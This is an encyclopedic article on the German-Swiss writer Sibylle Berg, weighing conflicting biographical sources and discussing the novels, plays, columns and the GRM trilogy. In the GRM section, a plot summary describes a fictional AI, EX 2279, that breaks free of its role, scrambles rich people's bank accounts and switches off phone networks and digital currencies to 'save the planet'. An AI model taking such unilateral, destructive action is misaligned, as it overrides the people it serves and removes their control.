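# Sibylle Berg: a career from Weimar to Swiss literature and the European Parliament

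## Early life in the GDR, the move to the West and the dispute over the record

Sibylle Berg, born in Weimar on 2 June 1962, is a German-Swiss novelist, playwright and columnist. Since July 2024 Berg has also sat in the European Parliament for Die PARTEI, a German satirical party. The career is unusual for its range and because theatres, magazines and newspapers have printed many conflicting details about the years before Berg's first novel in 1997.

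Berg, who identifies as non-binary, left communist East Germany (the GDR) in 1984, at twenty-one or twenty-two. According to *Sibylle Berg*, an author page by the Danish theatre agency Nordiska, Berg had worked as a puppeteer before they left Weimar. In *Sibylle Berg*, a short profile for the magazine Swiss Revue, Mazenauer (2020) writes that Berg then went straight to Ascona, in Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton of Ticino. There they took a course at the Scuola Teatro Dimitri, a theatre school that the Swiss clown Dimitri had founded in the 1970s.

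Berg then went to Hamburg, where Mazenauer says Berg studied oceanography and political science. The biography on Sibylle Berg's own website mentions only oceanography, studied "briefly" until Berg decided to write books. Berg lived on odd jobs. According to *Who‘s Afraid of Sibylle Berg*, a page on the film festival Frauenfilmfest's website about a 2015 documentary, Berg confirmed in the film having worked as a cleaner and a secretary, among other things, before a publisher showed any interest.

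Berg also wrote for magazines. Traduki's *Sibylle Berg*, a note from a literary network for south-eastern Europe, lists Das Magazin in Zurich, Allegra in Hamburg and the Zeit-Magazin. Nordiska dates the first magazine pieces in Hamburg to 1984, which would mean that Berg left Weimar, took the course in Ticino and published the first pieces within twelve months. That is possible, but the date is probably best treated as approximate.

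Berg moved to Zurich in 1996, became a Swiss citizen in 2012 and also holds German citizenship. According to Mazenauer, Berg was pleased in 2020 that after 24 years the public was starting to see them "as I have long seen myself, that is, as a Swiss author". That puts the move in 1996, so Berg's account and the standard chronology agree on at least this date.

### What leaving the GDR meant in 1984

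East Germans needed an exit visa to travel to Hamburg or anywhere else in West Germany. Crossing the border without permission was an offence called *ungesetzlicher Grenzübertritt* (unlawful border crossing), known colloquially as *Republikflucht* (desertion from the republic), and it carried a heavy fine or prison. Some people left lawfully, either with an official emigration permit or as political prisoners whose freedom the West German government had bought. Others escaped through third countries.

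By one estimate, 30,000 people a year left the GDR between 1984 and 1988. Few of them can have crossed the border illegally, because illegal crossings had already dropped to about 2,300 a year in the 1960s, after the GDR built the Berlin Wall, and they fell further as the border defences improved.

So the verb a biography uses for Berg's departure has some legal significance, and the sources differ. Mazenauer writes that Berg "emigrated", while Nordiska uses the neutral "left". *Sibylle Berg*, a contributor's note in the literary magazine The Offing, says Berg "fled" after the Stasi, the East German secret police, detained several close friends. None of the three mentions a route, a permit or a border crossing. Judging by the numbers alone, anyone who left that year more likely had official permission. "Fled" may also be a loose term for leaving under pressure but with papers, in which case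 the accounts describe the same departure.

### The birth year and the childhood

The conflict over Berg's birth year is the easiest to resolve. Some older author pages give 1968, but Mazenauer gives 1962, as does the Bundeswahlleiterin, the officer who oversees Germany's federal and European elections, in the entry for Berg as second on Die PARTEI's list in 2024. The election entry is much better evidence because an election authority works from nomination papers, while a theatre or magazine tends to work from press material. The rest of the chronology also fits the earlier date better. Someone born in 1968 would have been fifteen or sixteen in 1984, which is young for a working puppeteer and especially for a student of oceanography.

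All the accounts of Berg's childhood start in Weimar, but they differ after that. According to *Sibylle Berg*, a biography from the Maxim Gorki Theater, the Berlin theatre that has staged many of Berg's plays, Berg lived with a foster family in Constanta, a Romanian port on the Black Sea, and later in Israel and Germany. The text on Berg's own site also mentions the foster family and Israel, but it names no town for the foster family and adds "various countries that no longer exist" (presumably including the GDR). In The Offing's version, Berg grew up in Weimar in a Jewish family, with no mention of foster parents or Romania.

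Frauenfilmfest reports that Berg talks about a youth in East Germany in the 2015 documentary. In New Books in German's *GRIME. An interview with Sibylle Berg*, from the time of the novel's English release in December 2022, Berg explains choosing an American translator over a British one partly by being "an East German, with Russian-Romanian roots". Much of the interview is a running joke about private jets and a charity in Guernsey, but this answer seems serious.

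Several of these claims are compatible. Berg could have spent some years with a foster family in Constanta and also lived in Weimar as a youth. Romanian roots would at least give a reason for the placement, which the Gorki's biography does not explain. A Jewish family in Weimar could also have had Russian-Romanian roots. The stay in Israel is more plausible after 1984, since the GDR never had diplomatic relations with Israel, and the Gorki's "later" allows for that. But Berg cannot have spent most of their childhood in both Constanta and Weimar.

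The sources are weak on both sides of that point. The Offing's note is unreliable even on facts that are easy to check. It credits Berg with 19 novels, one more than Berg's own site lists today, yet it must be years older than the site's current text, because it counts 18 plays and the site counts 32. The Gorki worked with Berg for years and is more likely to have got its details from the author, but that does not make it an independent source. If an author or an agent supplies a biography, five theatres that print it are all repeating one source.

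Berg's author notes are odder than most. The one on Berg's site says that Berg can milk, drive a tractor and speak several foreign languages "moderately well". Traduki's note calls Berg a "dedicated chain smoker", but Berg's site says Berg does not smoke, and the Gorki places them in the Straight Edge movement, a subculture that grew out of punk and rejects alcohol, tobacco and drugs. Berg may have given up smoking, but the discrepancy is a reason to avoid relying heavily on a line in a theatre programme. Rowohlt Theater Verlag's *Sibylle Berg*, a note from the publisher of the plays, is more cautious. It begins with Berg's birth in Weimar and residence in Zurich, then turns to the work.

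### Honecker, the combat diver and the car accident

On 15 June 2023 the journalist Lucien Scherrer took up the subject in the Zurich daily Neue Zürcher Zeitung. The headline raised the question of whether three media reports about Berg were true: that Berg had clashed with Erich Honecker, who led the GDR from 1971 to 1989, served as an East German combat diver, and survived a terrible car accident. Other accounts of Berg's life support the three stories to quite different degrees.

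Descriptions of Berg's diving vary the most. Berg's own site lists "GST diving" alongside judo and kung fu. The GST, the Gesellschaft für Sport und Technik (Society for Sport and Technology), was a mass organisation that prepared young East Germans for military service through sports such as shooting, parachuting and diving. The Gorki's biography gives the same list, but with "military diving" in place of "GST diving". By the time of the 2023 headline, the phrase in use was "combat diver".

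A teenager could dive with a GST club without ever joining the armed forces, while a combat diver belonged to a specialised military unit. An editor or translator may have replaced "GST" with "military" because readers might not know the term, and a journalist may then have turned that into combat diving to enliven a profile, but this is a guess. Berg's own site now carries the mildest version, which does not amount to service as a combat diver.

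Wiltrud Baier and Sigrun Köhler spent two years filming Berg for the 2015 documentary *Wer hat Angst vor Sibylle Berg?* (*Who's Afraid of Sibylle Berg?*). A festival synopsis mentions ice diving among the practical skills that people could learn in the GDR. It also says that this life, "from GDR refugee to best-selling author", almost sounds like Berg's own invention. The remark was meant as praise, but eight years later a newspaper seriously raised the question of whether Berg had invented it.

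The evidence for the accident is Berg's own account, reported secondhand. Frauenfilmfest reports that in the film Berg "recalls a devastating accident" and comments on it drily. A 2016 review of the film on the blog Kulturfüchsin specifies a car accident at the age of thirty, which would put it in 1992 or 1993, during the Hamburg years or shortly after them. Neither page gives a place, an exact date or any document from the time. The blogger was also wary of the material, and found the line between truth and exaggeration fluid in Berg's telling. An accident of that kind ought to have left records, and Berg's memory of it is still evidence, but a deliberately playful film is a poor source for either.

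The Honecker story has the least evidence. Neither Berg's site nor the notes from the Gorki, Nordiska and The Offing mention him, and the closest they come to a confrontation with the state is The Offing's line about friends in Stasi detention. The omission proves little, because the notes are only a paragraph or two long and the anecdote could have been cut for space. Still, an agency trying to sell an author's plays abroad would have had good reason to include it.

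### Berg on the stories

Berg discussed a different story of this kind in The Berliner's *Sibylle Berg’s state of emergency*, an interview from shortly before two Berlin theatres opened their seasons in September 2023. The interview does not mention the Zurich article. The interviewer asked about training at a clown school, a detail that had circulated for years (Kulturfüchsin mentions a failed education at a "Clownschule"). Berg denied it, calling it "an amusing story that journalists copy from each other". Berg said the story gets from newspapers onto Wikipedia, which journalists then treat as proof. But Berg then admitted, "between us", to having taken a three-month course at a school oriented towards acrobatics, before knowing what to study.

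Berg did not name the school, but the description matches the course in Ticino that Mazenauer and Nordiska report. The length and the timing before the Hamburg studies fit, and the teaching is of the kind one would expect at a school founded by a clown. If it is the same course, the clown story exaggerates a real event, a few months at Dimitri's school, into an education as a clown. The diving story may have been exaggerated in the same way, from a sports club to a military unit. The same cannot safely be assumed of the stories about Honecker or the accident, because there is no comparable statement from Berg to compare with the printed versions.

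Berg gave The Berliner two reasons for not correcting false stories, that "my private life is private" and that it doesn't matter. The first is consistent with Berg's years of campaigning for data protection. But when an author leaves a false story uncorrected, readers can't tell it from the true ones and come to doubt those too. In its introduction, The Berliner calls Berg's life "the stuff of myth" and says that many false stories about it circulate, and that the tongue-in-cheek documentary, in which Berg took part, contributed to them.

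The text on Berg's site now covers the 2024 election, so it has changed at least once since the Zurich article. It still mentions the foster family and the diving, but not Constanta, and it does not use the word "military". A few lines later, Berg writes, "Privacy means privacy because it is private."

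## Novels, plays and columns from 1997 to 2020

Berg's debut as a novelist came in 1997, when Reclam in Leipzig published *Ein paar Leute suchen das Glück und lachen sich tot*. The title means roughly that some people go looking for happiness and die laughing. The 180-page book cost 16 marks. Berg was by then an experienced magazine writer, and the novel resembles magazine columns in its very short pieces, chatty voice, and subjects like love, ageing and body weight.

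### The first novel

*Ein paar Leute suchen das Glück und lachen sich tot* (Berg, 1997) opens with chapters of one to three pages, whose titles say what a character is doing, such as "Vera drinks coffee", "Ruth is bored" and "Tom goes away". Vera is an office worker just past thirty. Her husband Helge plays the piano in a hotel bar and takes money from drunk guests for sex. Nora, apparently their daughter, is a schoolgirl who has stopped eating and believes this has made her strong. Ruth had pictured old age as a house in Nice full of people dancing on tables, but she lives in a retirement home. Tom is looking for a woman who will stand with him at Christmas in front of a toy train in a shop window.

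Very little happens in these chapters. On a warm evening Vera lays her hand on Helge's. His hand doesn't move, so she pretends to need hers to brush back some hair, then goes inside to wash up and think about what to wear to the office. The sentences often lack a verb or a subject and are full of spoken filler. Some of the comedy is almost cartoonish, as when Vera says "Congratulations" to her empty kitchen and the word shivers, crawls under the sink and dies.

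Only one of the ten protagonists survives in Sibylle Berg's novel *A Few People Search For Happiness And Laugh Themselves To Death*, according to a Times Literary Supplement review quoted on Berg's website. The reviewer thought Berg seemed to enjoy the gruesome details, but defended the novel against a German critic who had called it "German trash", citing its sympathy for the characters.

Holm Friebe found no such sympathy. In *Geruch wie tote Socken* ("A Smell Like Dead Socks"), a review for the left-wing weekly Jungle World, Friebe (1997) called the style "infantile realism" and complained that every character thinks and talks exactly as Berg writes. He is partly right. Ruth is a pensioner, but she talks in much the same slack, sulky idiom as Tom, and nearly everybody finds nearly everything *blöd* (stupid). But Friebe also wrote that the characters are all around 29, which is plainly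 wrong for Ruth and Nora. The voices also differ in rhythm, with Nora's sentences clipped and certain ("I have a goal"), while Vera's tend to wander.

The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung's reviewer, also quoted on Berg's site, saw the novel's impoverished language as part of a portrait of the 1990s, a decade of apathy in which "there isn't much left of language either". On that reading, the characters sound alike because they have all run out of things to say. Melicherová (2014), in a Czech thesis, treats the novel as representative of the decade's German pop literature, alongside Christian Kracht's *Faserland* and Benjamin von Stuckrad-Barre's *Soloalbum*.

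Friebe also mentioned that Berg liked to pass for 29, which in 1997 implied a birth year of 1968. This may be the source of the wrong date on older author pages.

There is no good source for the often repeated claims that fifty publishers turned the novel down and that it sold about 400,000 copies. Fifty is suspiciously round, and the story usually comes without the name of a single publisher. The Offing puts sales at more than 300,000, but in the same author's note that miscounts Berg's novels. Sales in the hundreds of thousands are believable because, according to Berg's site, schools in Germany and elsewhere teach the novel, and in 2017 Reclam published an anniversary edition in its Universal-Bibliothek, the cheap series that German pupils buy for class. It is hard to be more exact without a figure from Reclam.

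### *Vielen Dank für das Leben*

Literary juries were slow to recognise Berg. *Amerika* (1999) won the Marburg Literature Prize in 2000, and Berg received the Wolfgang Koeppen Prize in 2008. The prize list on Berg's website also includes a place on the 2010 German Book Prize longlist. That date is probably a year late, since the novel, *Der Mann schläft* (The Man Sleeps), appeared in 2009 and competed that autumn.

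*Vielen Dank für das Leben* (Thank You for This Life, 2012) is much bigger than the first novel, following one person from birth to death over more than sixty years and through two political systems. *Ästhetik einer engagierten Gegenwartsliteratur* (Sparer, 2019), a Vienna master's thesis on politically committed literature, gives the fullest account of the novel. The plot has three dated parts: 1966–2000, 2000–2010 and 2010–2030. Before each part, the story stops for a short section on the state of society.

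Toto's mother, a depressed alcoholic in the GDR, gives birth in 1966 to an intersex child and registers it as a boy. Toto grows up in a children's home, where the others torment him for being large and different. He has one friend, Kasimir, but a staff member ends the friendship after a single night. When Toto is fourteen, a farming couple buys him and makes him work without pay. There he finds sheet music and decides he wants to make people happy by singing. Two years later a tour group smuggles him to the West, which looks and feels much like the East.

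Kasimir, meanwhile, has become a securities trader who enjoys cruelty. He recognises Toto, who doesn't recognise him, and decides to torment and kill his old friend. Kasimir causes much of Toto's bad luck from then on. He finds Toto a job singing in a nightclub, then has him thrown out. Later, he uses a failed opera singer to get Toto to donate a kidney, and bribes a doctor to let Toto die on the operating table. The doctor backs out after meeting Toto and having a kind of religious experience. Another doctor in the plot implants radioactive material in Toto's womb to kill him slowly.

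Toto learns about being intersex only after this operation. Toto decides to live as a woman, and the narrator switches from "he" to "she". She takes a factory job, where her colleagues beat her up, and then one in an old people's home, where she spends her time comforting the residents and gets sacked. By the last part, climate disasters have made parts of the earth uninhabitable and most of nature is plastic. Toto and Kasimir live together in Paris, which is now a museum for tourists. Kasimir plans to tell her everything just before she dies, but he falls in love with her, hits her and leaves. She ends up in a care home on morphine, where her singing moves the staff, who are ashamed of being moved. A recording comes out after her death and doesn't sell.

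Sparer points out that the novel resembles a coming-of-age story in reverse, except that society gets worse while Toto stays the same. Toto has no sexual desire and doesn't get angry, which gives other people very little to control. In Sparer's reading this provokes them, because someone who ignores the rules without suffering for it casts doubt on what everyone else has put up with. This explains the resemblance between East and West in the novel better than a simple dislike of both would, since the GDR and the consumer society that follows it demand different things but both punish people who don't fit.

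Keeping the hero unchanged for 400 pages is also a risk, and the reviews that Sparer collects disagree about whether it works. Roman Bucheli, in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, granted that the story was sharp but felt that Berg kept spoiling it with "morally well-meant plain speaking". He argued that the reader has already agreed that the world is badly arranged, but Berg forces the point again every fifty pages. Andrea Hanna Hünninger, in Die Zeit, complained that Berg unmasks types whom others unmasked long ago, but liked the book for being disturbing and found at least one marvellous phrase in nearly every chapter. Steffen Martus, in the Frankfurter Rundschau, thought the passion of the writing contradicted the gloom of the story.

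In a speech honouring a Swiss Book Prize nominee, an occasion when harsh criticism was unlikely, Alexandra Kedves praised the novel as a society column stretched over seven decades. New Books in German's *The Gift of Life* was equally favourable and repeated a comparison with Michel Houellebecq and Elfriede Jelinek, but New Books in German aims to interest English-language publishers in German books. An English translation by Ben Knight followed in 2014. Berg later turned the novel into a play, *Toto or Thank You for Life*, and wrote song lyrics for it.

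Berg has tended to answer critics in general terms. Berg's *Gold*, a collection of magazine work from 2000, reprints choice passages from famous critics' reviews of Berg's books. In an August 2014 column, which Sparer quotes, Berg told people who argue about art in newspapers to try making something extraordinary themselves, and to stop beheading whatever is odd or hard to classify. The novel has a similar passage, in which the few people who care about art want only to find what they already know. This is a fair reply to a critic who finds Berg too strange, but it doesn't really answer Bucheli's objection that the novel's moral is too familiar.

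### The column and the list of women

The 2014 piece appeared in "Fragen Sie Frau Sibylle" (Ask Mrs Sibylle), the column that Berg began on the news site Spiegel Online in January 2011. It ran weekly until March 2018 and then fortnightly. The name suggests an advice column. It is also the subtitle of *Wie halte ich das nur alles aus?* ("How Am I Supposed to Stand All This?") (Berg, 2013), a book in which each piece opens with a question or problem, but the answers are rarely of practical use.

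In one of them, Berg announces that the secret rulers of the world have run out of ideas and have hired Berg to reorganise the world from next week. All debts are cancelled. The stock exchanges close, and the state takes over banks, transport, schools and producers of basic foods. Everyone gets a basic income, all drugs are legal, and growth is forbidden, because "we don't need growth, we need quiet".

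Because the column is framed as a joke, it is hard to say how much of it Berg means. Some of it is ordinary left-wing policy, but the list also includes money backed by gold and silver, an idea more popular with free-market libertarians. The column is also less liberal than it sounds. Everyone may live as they please, but would-be parents must have their sanity checked by "loving neurologists", and experts chosen in consultation with Berg replace every government. Berg seems aware of the problem, having ended the column by supposing that readers have much better ideas and wondering what they are.

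Another column is about constant protest. Its references to contaminated cucumbers and a dispute over circumcision date it to about 2012. Berg argues that people have become addicted to the feeling that being loud influences the world, so they rage for two days and then move on to a new problem. Berg doesn't claim to be above this, and switches from "we" to "I", admits to being overwhelmed, and proposes that someone put us all to bed like children. The column is better as a description of what reading the news feels like than as an argument, which is weak because some of its examples, such as the protests against the Stuttgart 21 railway project, lasted for years.

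A third piece, about suicide between Christmas and New Year, is almost sentimental. Berg imagines ringing lonely people's doorbells and leading them by the hand to a club with an open fire, good food and films. They start to talk out of sheer embarrassment, and some fall asleep on a stranger's shoulder. The piece suggests that Berg is not simply a pessimist, although Berg would do all this only "in a life" with more courage and energy.

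In August 2018 the weekly Die Zeit published a canon of works that every educated person should know, compiled by its editor Thomas Kerstan. It included very few women. Within weeks, Berg and ten others, among them the historian Hedwig Richter and the columnist Margarete Stokowski, published their own canon on Spiegel Online and the Swiss site Watson. They named 145 women and three groups of women artists, in fields from science and technology to politics, literature and art.

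### Travel reports

*Wunderbare Jahre. Als wir noch die Welt bereisten* (Wonderful Years. When We Still Travelled the World, 2016) collects Berg's reports from places as different as Bayreuth and the Amazon. In *Zwischen Schein und Realität* ("Between Appearance and Reality"), Komorowski (2025) reads them using the French theorist Jean Baudrillard's concept of the "simulacrum", an image that no longer refers to anything real but that people treat as reality. According to Komorowski, Berg first builds up such an image, usually one readers know from films or television, and then contrasts it with facts.

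The Los Angeles report starts with a dream of buying a red wooden house with a veranda and banana plants. Joggers who all seem to be called Bob say hello, the villas get bigger towards the sea, and in bad weather thousands of homeless people appear on the streets. Then Berg goes to Compton, a few kilometres away, and the prose turns into a list of crimes for 2010: 65 murders, 40 rapes, 474 robberies and 1,157 assaults. Berg flees back to the hills, to the Los Angeles "I always meant when I meant Los Angeles". Komorowski takes the crime figures from Berg's text without comparing them with police statistics, so they are better evidence of Berg's method than of life in Compton.

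Berg's report on Prince William's wedding in 2011 mimics an official document ("hereinafter referred to only as the event"). She expects three billion viewers and counts the aristocrats on the guest list as "forty head". At the end she is crying in a small hotel while the television repeats the day's pictures. A postscript then mentions a report by Baroness Caroline Cox, according to which Muslim women in Britain have become second-class citizens as sharia law spreads. The contrast is effective, but Komorowski is too generous in treating the postscript as the sober reality behind the spectacle. Cox had campaigned against sharia councils in the House of Lords for years, and the postscript gives only her side of the dispute.

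According to Komorowski, Berg drops the irony only once, in a report from Bangladesh dated 24 March 1994. It tells the life of Parul, who sews pockets onto trousers for Western customers for about a euro a day. (The wage must have been converted later, because the euro didn't exist in 1994.) Parul has to marry a stranger at thirteen. He beats her until she is ill and replaces her with another woman, and Parul dies.

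In the introduction, Berg fondly remembers a time when people could travel anywhere and nothing would happen to them. Komorowski concludes that this carefree past is an illusion, which Berg creates in order to destroy. The report from Bangladesh supports that view, because the world was evidently no kinder in 1994.

Berg's early reporting also contained clichés. Friebe's 1997 review quotes her piece on Cambodia for the Zeit-Magazin, which describes Asians as small, smiling and friendly. Friebe found a second version in the women's magazine Allegra, in which the reason for the trip was a karate teacher called Frank.

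### The plays

Komorowski also discusses *Schau, da geht die Sonne unter* (Look, the Sun Is Going Down), a play from the early 2000s. A man and a woman, called only "he" and "she", stop waiting for ideal partners and find some comfort in each other. The next morning he dies in a car accident. Like this one, most of Berg's early plays have characters and a plot, though the plot can be very odd. In *Helges Leben* (Helge's Life, 2000), animals have taken over the world and watch an ordinary man's life as an evening's entertainment run by God and Death.

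Berg's scripts for the Maxim Gorki Theater in Berlin are mostly one long stream of speech, and the director decides how many people speak it and who gets which line. In *Es sagt mir nichts, das sogenannte Draußen* (The So-Called Outside Means Nothing to Me, 2013), a young woman sits in her flat while friends and her mother reach her by phone and computer. She comments on all of this, and on her body, men and the world outside. Sebastian Nübling, who directed the premiere, gave this one voice to four young actresses, who spoke in chorus, interrupted each other and danced. With a single performer, the text might sound like one person's bad mood, but with four it becomes the complaint of a whole age group. The arrangement also suits Berg's writing because Friebe had objected that all the characters talk alike, which is not a problem when they are all meant to be the same person.

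Critics polled by the magazine Theater heute chose Berg's *Und jetzt: die Welt!* (And Now: The World!) as play of the year in 2014. Rowohlt, the publisher of the plays, uses that title, while Berg's website uses the other half of the full title, *Es sagt mir nichts*. The radio version won the Hörspielpreis der Kriegsblinden, a major German prize for radio drama, in 2016.

Nübling and Berg brought the woman back at later ages. In *Und dann kam Mirna* (And Then Came Mirna, 2015) she is in her thirties, has a daughter and plans to move to the country. The daughter, Mirna, is far more sensible than her mother, and Nübling put four girls on stage opposite the four women. The play won the audience award at the Mülheim Theatre Days in 2016 and the Friedrich Luft Prize for the best production in Berlin and Potsdam. Berg's site dates the Luft Prize to 2016, while other lists date it to 2015. The play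 premiered in September 2015, so the prize was probably for that year and the jury presented it the following year.

In *Nach uns das All* (After Us, the Universe, 2017), the women train for a flight to Mars to leave a Europe that the far right has taken over. Neither Berg's list nor Rowohlt's includes a prize for it.

*Hass-Triptychon – Wege aus der Krise* (Hate Triptych – Ways out of the Crisis, 2019) is not part of this series. Ersan Mondtag directed it for the Vienna Festival and the Gorki, and dressed the frustrated inhabitants of a dreary town as trolls. A "hate master" stirs them up until they turn violent. The column on outrage has a similar subject, but the anger in the play doesn't fade after two days. In 2019 the play won Berg the author's award at the Nestroy Theatre Prizes, Austria's main theatre awards.

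The last of the four plays with Nübling, *Und sicher ist mit mir die Welt verschwunden* (And Surely the World Has Disappeared with Me), opened at the Gorki on 24 October 2020. The woman is now old and dying in hospital, and she looks back on a life she thinks amounted to little. German theatres closed again because of the pandemic nine days after the opening, but the play still won the Theater heute poll in 2021, and Mülheim nominated it for its main prize. Rowohlt counts eight Mülheim nominations for Berg since 2000, beginning with the stage version of the first novel, but Berg has never won that prize.

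## GRM. Brainfuck, its two sequels and the Swiss prizes

Berg published *GRM. Brainfuck* in spring 2019 and finished the story in two more novels over the next six years. In the first book, four children grow up in a Britain that is becoming a digital dictatorship, and a revolution fails. In *RCE* (2022), hackers try again across Europe and bring the system down. *PNR: La Bella Vita* (2025) is about what people build afterwards.

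### *GRM. Brainfuck*

Berg's novel *GRM. Brainfuck* (2019) begins in Rochdale, a town near Manchester. The narrator would like to stuff the town and put it in a museum as a warning against pointless building. The post offices and supermarkets have closed because people order everything online, and there is a metal fence every few metres. Don, a girl of seven or nearly eight who has been angry since birth, wants a fence around her bed to keep her brother out.

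Berg introduces the characters with short data profiles, like entries in a police file. Don's danger potential is "high", and her interests are grime, karate and sweets. Hannah's profile lists her outstanding characteristics as "none" but includes loving parents. The narrator soon explains that their love will later save her from a great deal, including suicide.

Hannah's mother dies, and her father kills himself under the influence of a commercial online platform. Peter's mother, a Polish migrant, leaves him for a Russian oligarch, and he stops speaking after a rape. Karen, a highly intelligent girl with albinism, comes under the control of a local man who drugs her and runs a child abuse ring. Berg based this part on a real case in Rochdale, in which a court jailed a gang of men in 2012.

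The four run away to London, move into a derelict building, bury their phones and make a list of the adults they want to punish. Berg keeps leaving this thriller-like plot to write about politicians, programmers and spies, and to give the narrator's opinions. In a Washington Post review reprinted on Berg's site, Ron Charles called the murder plot "no more than a watermark on the pages".

The "GRM" of the title is grime, a fast, aggressive relative of hip-hop that came out of east London in the early 2000s. To Don it sounds the way she would like to feel, "angry and dangerous". Berg told New Books in German that nearly all the young people they met while researching in the north of England listened to grime. Berg also said they played it non-stop while writing, to stay in its rhythm. On the page, Berg breaks a sentence after a name or an "and", then starts the next line with a capital letter,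 a bit like a rapper taking a breath. This suits Don's anger but becomes tiring over 634 pages.

Brainfuck is a programming language that the Swiss student Urban Müller invented in 1993. It has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, and even experienced programmers struggle to read it. According to the Swiss news report *Sibylle Berg erhält 12. Schweizer Buchpreis* (1815.ch, 2019), the Swiss Book Prize juror Christine Richard said that Berg had modelled the novel's fragmentary language on Brainfuck. That overstates the resemblance, since Berg's sentences are easy to understand, but the book does contain real Brainfuck code. It is the language of EX 2279, an artificial intelligence that appears occasionally among the human characters.

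### Basic income, chips and karma points

In the novel's Britain, robots and software have eliminated most jobs and the middle class. The state pays a basic income only to people who accept a microchip implant, and it uses the chip's data about them to award or deduct "karma" points. People lose points for swearing, wasting resources or not exercising, and those who lose too many may have their power cut off or their health insurance reduced. They can earn points by informing on others. Few people refuse the chip, because without work they need the income for food and housing.

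The system depends on combining the basic income with the points. An unconditional income would make people more independent of the government, and a government that could only deduct points would have much less to threaten them with. Berg had wished for a basic income for everyone in an earlier column, so the target here is presumably the conditions. Charles summed up the results as more "recycling, courteous driving and mental illness".

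Swissinfo's *Author Sybille Berg wins 2019 Swiss Book Prize* (2019) describes a Britain "in which artificial intelligence has taken control". Von Gunten's *Is this life?* (2020), a review for Swiss Revue, more accurately names algorithms, AI and a few ageing politicians as the rulers. For most of the novel the machines serve rich men, some of them aristocrats and some programmers. The AI EX 2279 becomes independent only gradually. It scrambles the bank accounts of the very rich and learns to make jokes. It also decides to save the planet by switching off phone networks and digital currencies, apparently without considering that it needs electronics too.

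The human resistance does worse. In London, Hannah meets a group of young people called the Baby-hackers, who have worked for three years on an internet that the state can't watch. They hope to start a revolution by exposing what the rulers do with everybody's data, but it fizzles out. The four friends drift apart and adapt, and Karen even goes to work in the technology sector.

The Thalia Theater in Hamburg staged the novel as a musical in 2021. Ruff Sqwad Arts, a British charity that teaches grime to disadvantaged young people, wrote the score.

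### Where the material came from

Berg had already written about machines running people's lives. In 2016 Berg and the artist Claus Richter put on a 20-minute play at the Frieze London art fair in which robots are in charge of everyone. It was about what would happen to unemployed people and unwanted refugees after a "fourth industrial revolution". Berg's site links the piece with *Wonderland Ave.*, Berg's play on the same premise. Richter later designed the cover of *GRM*.

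For the novel, Berg travelled repeatedly to Liverpool, Salford, Rochdale and other English towns over two years and talked to social workers, academics, investigative journalists and residents. Berg told New Books in German that they chose England because the English "invented capitalism" and led Europe in privatisation and surveillance. When the interviewer, Seán Williams, asked whether the book might seem judgemental about Rochdale, Berg answered that most people there had not chosen to live without prospects and that "Rochdale is everywhere in the West".

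In the same period Berg interviewed scientists, from neuropsychologists to marine ecologists, and published the conversations in 2020 as *Nerds retten die Welt* ("Nerds Save the World"). Berg often opens by asking whether the expert has already worried about the state of the world that day.

The politics in *GRM* closely resemble a prediction that the sociologist Wilhelm Heitmeyer made in 2001. Heitmeyer, who has studied right-wing extremism since the 1980s, told Berg that he had expected authoritarian capitalism, social disintegration and a hollowed-out democracy to produce a rabid right-wing populism. In his account, people feel that they have lost control after a series of crises, from the attacks of 2001 to the arrival of refugees in 2015, and the far right offers to restore it.

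Berg then asked whether there was one big plan behind it all. Heitmeyer dismissed such theories, saying that nobody can plan crises of this kind. Berg pointed to billionaire donors and organised online campaigns, and Heitmeyer agreed that the money and the organisation were real. The novel is closer to Berg's suspicion than to Heitmeyer's answer. In one scene, drunken aristocrats decide that they must stir up people's fears again, just after one of them has mistaken an umbrella stand for a waiter and urinated in it. They have a plan, but they hardly seem capable of carrying out a very complicated one.

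Valerie Hudson, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, argued that countries with many more men than women tend to have more crime and unrest, which leads to calls for order and helps autocrats. Berg wondered whether reproduction without men might be a pleasant solution. Hudson replied that some scientists were also trying to do without women, and that the sexes had better learn to live together. "Now you've destroyed my hope," said Berg. Both experts' answers were less gloomy than Berg's questions, and Hudson ended by saying that no boy is born with a disposition to hurt women. *GRM* has little of this optimism, and nearly all its men are cruel, ridiculous or both.

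### *RCE*

In computer security, remote code execution means that an attacker uses a flaw in the software on someone else's computer to run their own code there, often from another country. Depending on the flaw, the attacker may be able to steal data or take over the whole machine.

A synopsis of *RCE* on Sibylle Berg's website describes a Western Europe in which the rich have won and nobody protests any more. AI "is making more and more people superfluous", the state locks up refugees, and homeless people disappear without a trace. In *GRM* the state pays the people it has no use for in return for obedience, but in *RCE* some of them vanish, so being superfluous there means more than being unemployed.

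Berliner Ensemble's *RCE*, a page about the Berlin theatre's stage version, gives the fullest account of the plan. Five hackers reason that if all of life now runs through networks, they can restart society there, but they have to crash it first. They make videos that mix facts with half-true propaganda, tailored to different splinter groups, to frighten an already anxious population into acting as a mass. With allies across Europe, they then break into other people's systems to manipulate news, money flows and supply chains until everything collapses.

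The Baby-hackers in *GRM* had hoped that the truth would be enough. Their successors have given up that hope and manipulate people much as the owners of the big platforms do. The theatre's text treats this with some irony. The five are "of course the good guys", but the text leaves open who will take over the system and for what purpose. In Heitmeyer's view, frightened people who feel they have lost control tend to turn to the far right, so a campaign of half-true videos might well have helped the autocrats instead.

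According to the Berliner Ensemble, all the digital technology in *RCE* already exists and is in use. That is plausible for the surveillance technology, given Berg's research. It is much less plausible that a handful of hackers could bring down Europe's economy and create a better society by doing so.

Kay Voges directed the Berlin production and adapted the novel with Sibylle Baschung. Critics polled by Theater heute chose the production's video work as the best of the year. The theatre scheduled a revival for October 2026.

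### *PNR: La Bella Vita*

The last novel, *PNR*, appeared on 9 October 2025 and, at 416 pages, is much shorter than the first. Kiepenheuer & Witsch's page for the book describes a world after capitalism in which people are surprised to find they can live "without fear and without selling your life to an employer". They have to reorganise housing and farming, decide how to go on holiday and work out what to do with the bureaucracy. Don is in Italy, which the publisher calls the best place to build something new on the ruins.

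In *From Dystopia to Utopia*, a conference paper from Istanbul University, Lorenz (2026) adds that the novel is set two years after the revolution, when Europe is trying to become an anarchist utopia without nation states. In its 93 chapters, Berg makes 93 proposals for a constitution of "the beautiful life". Her earlier column about reorganising the world was also largely a list of new rules, on a smaller scale.

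Lorenz thinks highly of the trilogy and places it in the tradition of Bertolt Brecht's "intervening thinking", which tries to change a situation as well as explain it. Lorenz also believes it points to real ways out of the crisis. Some of the 93 proposals may well be useful, but Berg's constitution is easier to write because it only has to work after a revolution has removed the old financial system, "gently", as the publisher puts it. In reality, the people who own land, companies and government bonds would fight most of these changes.

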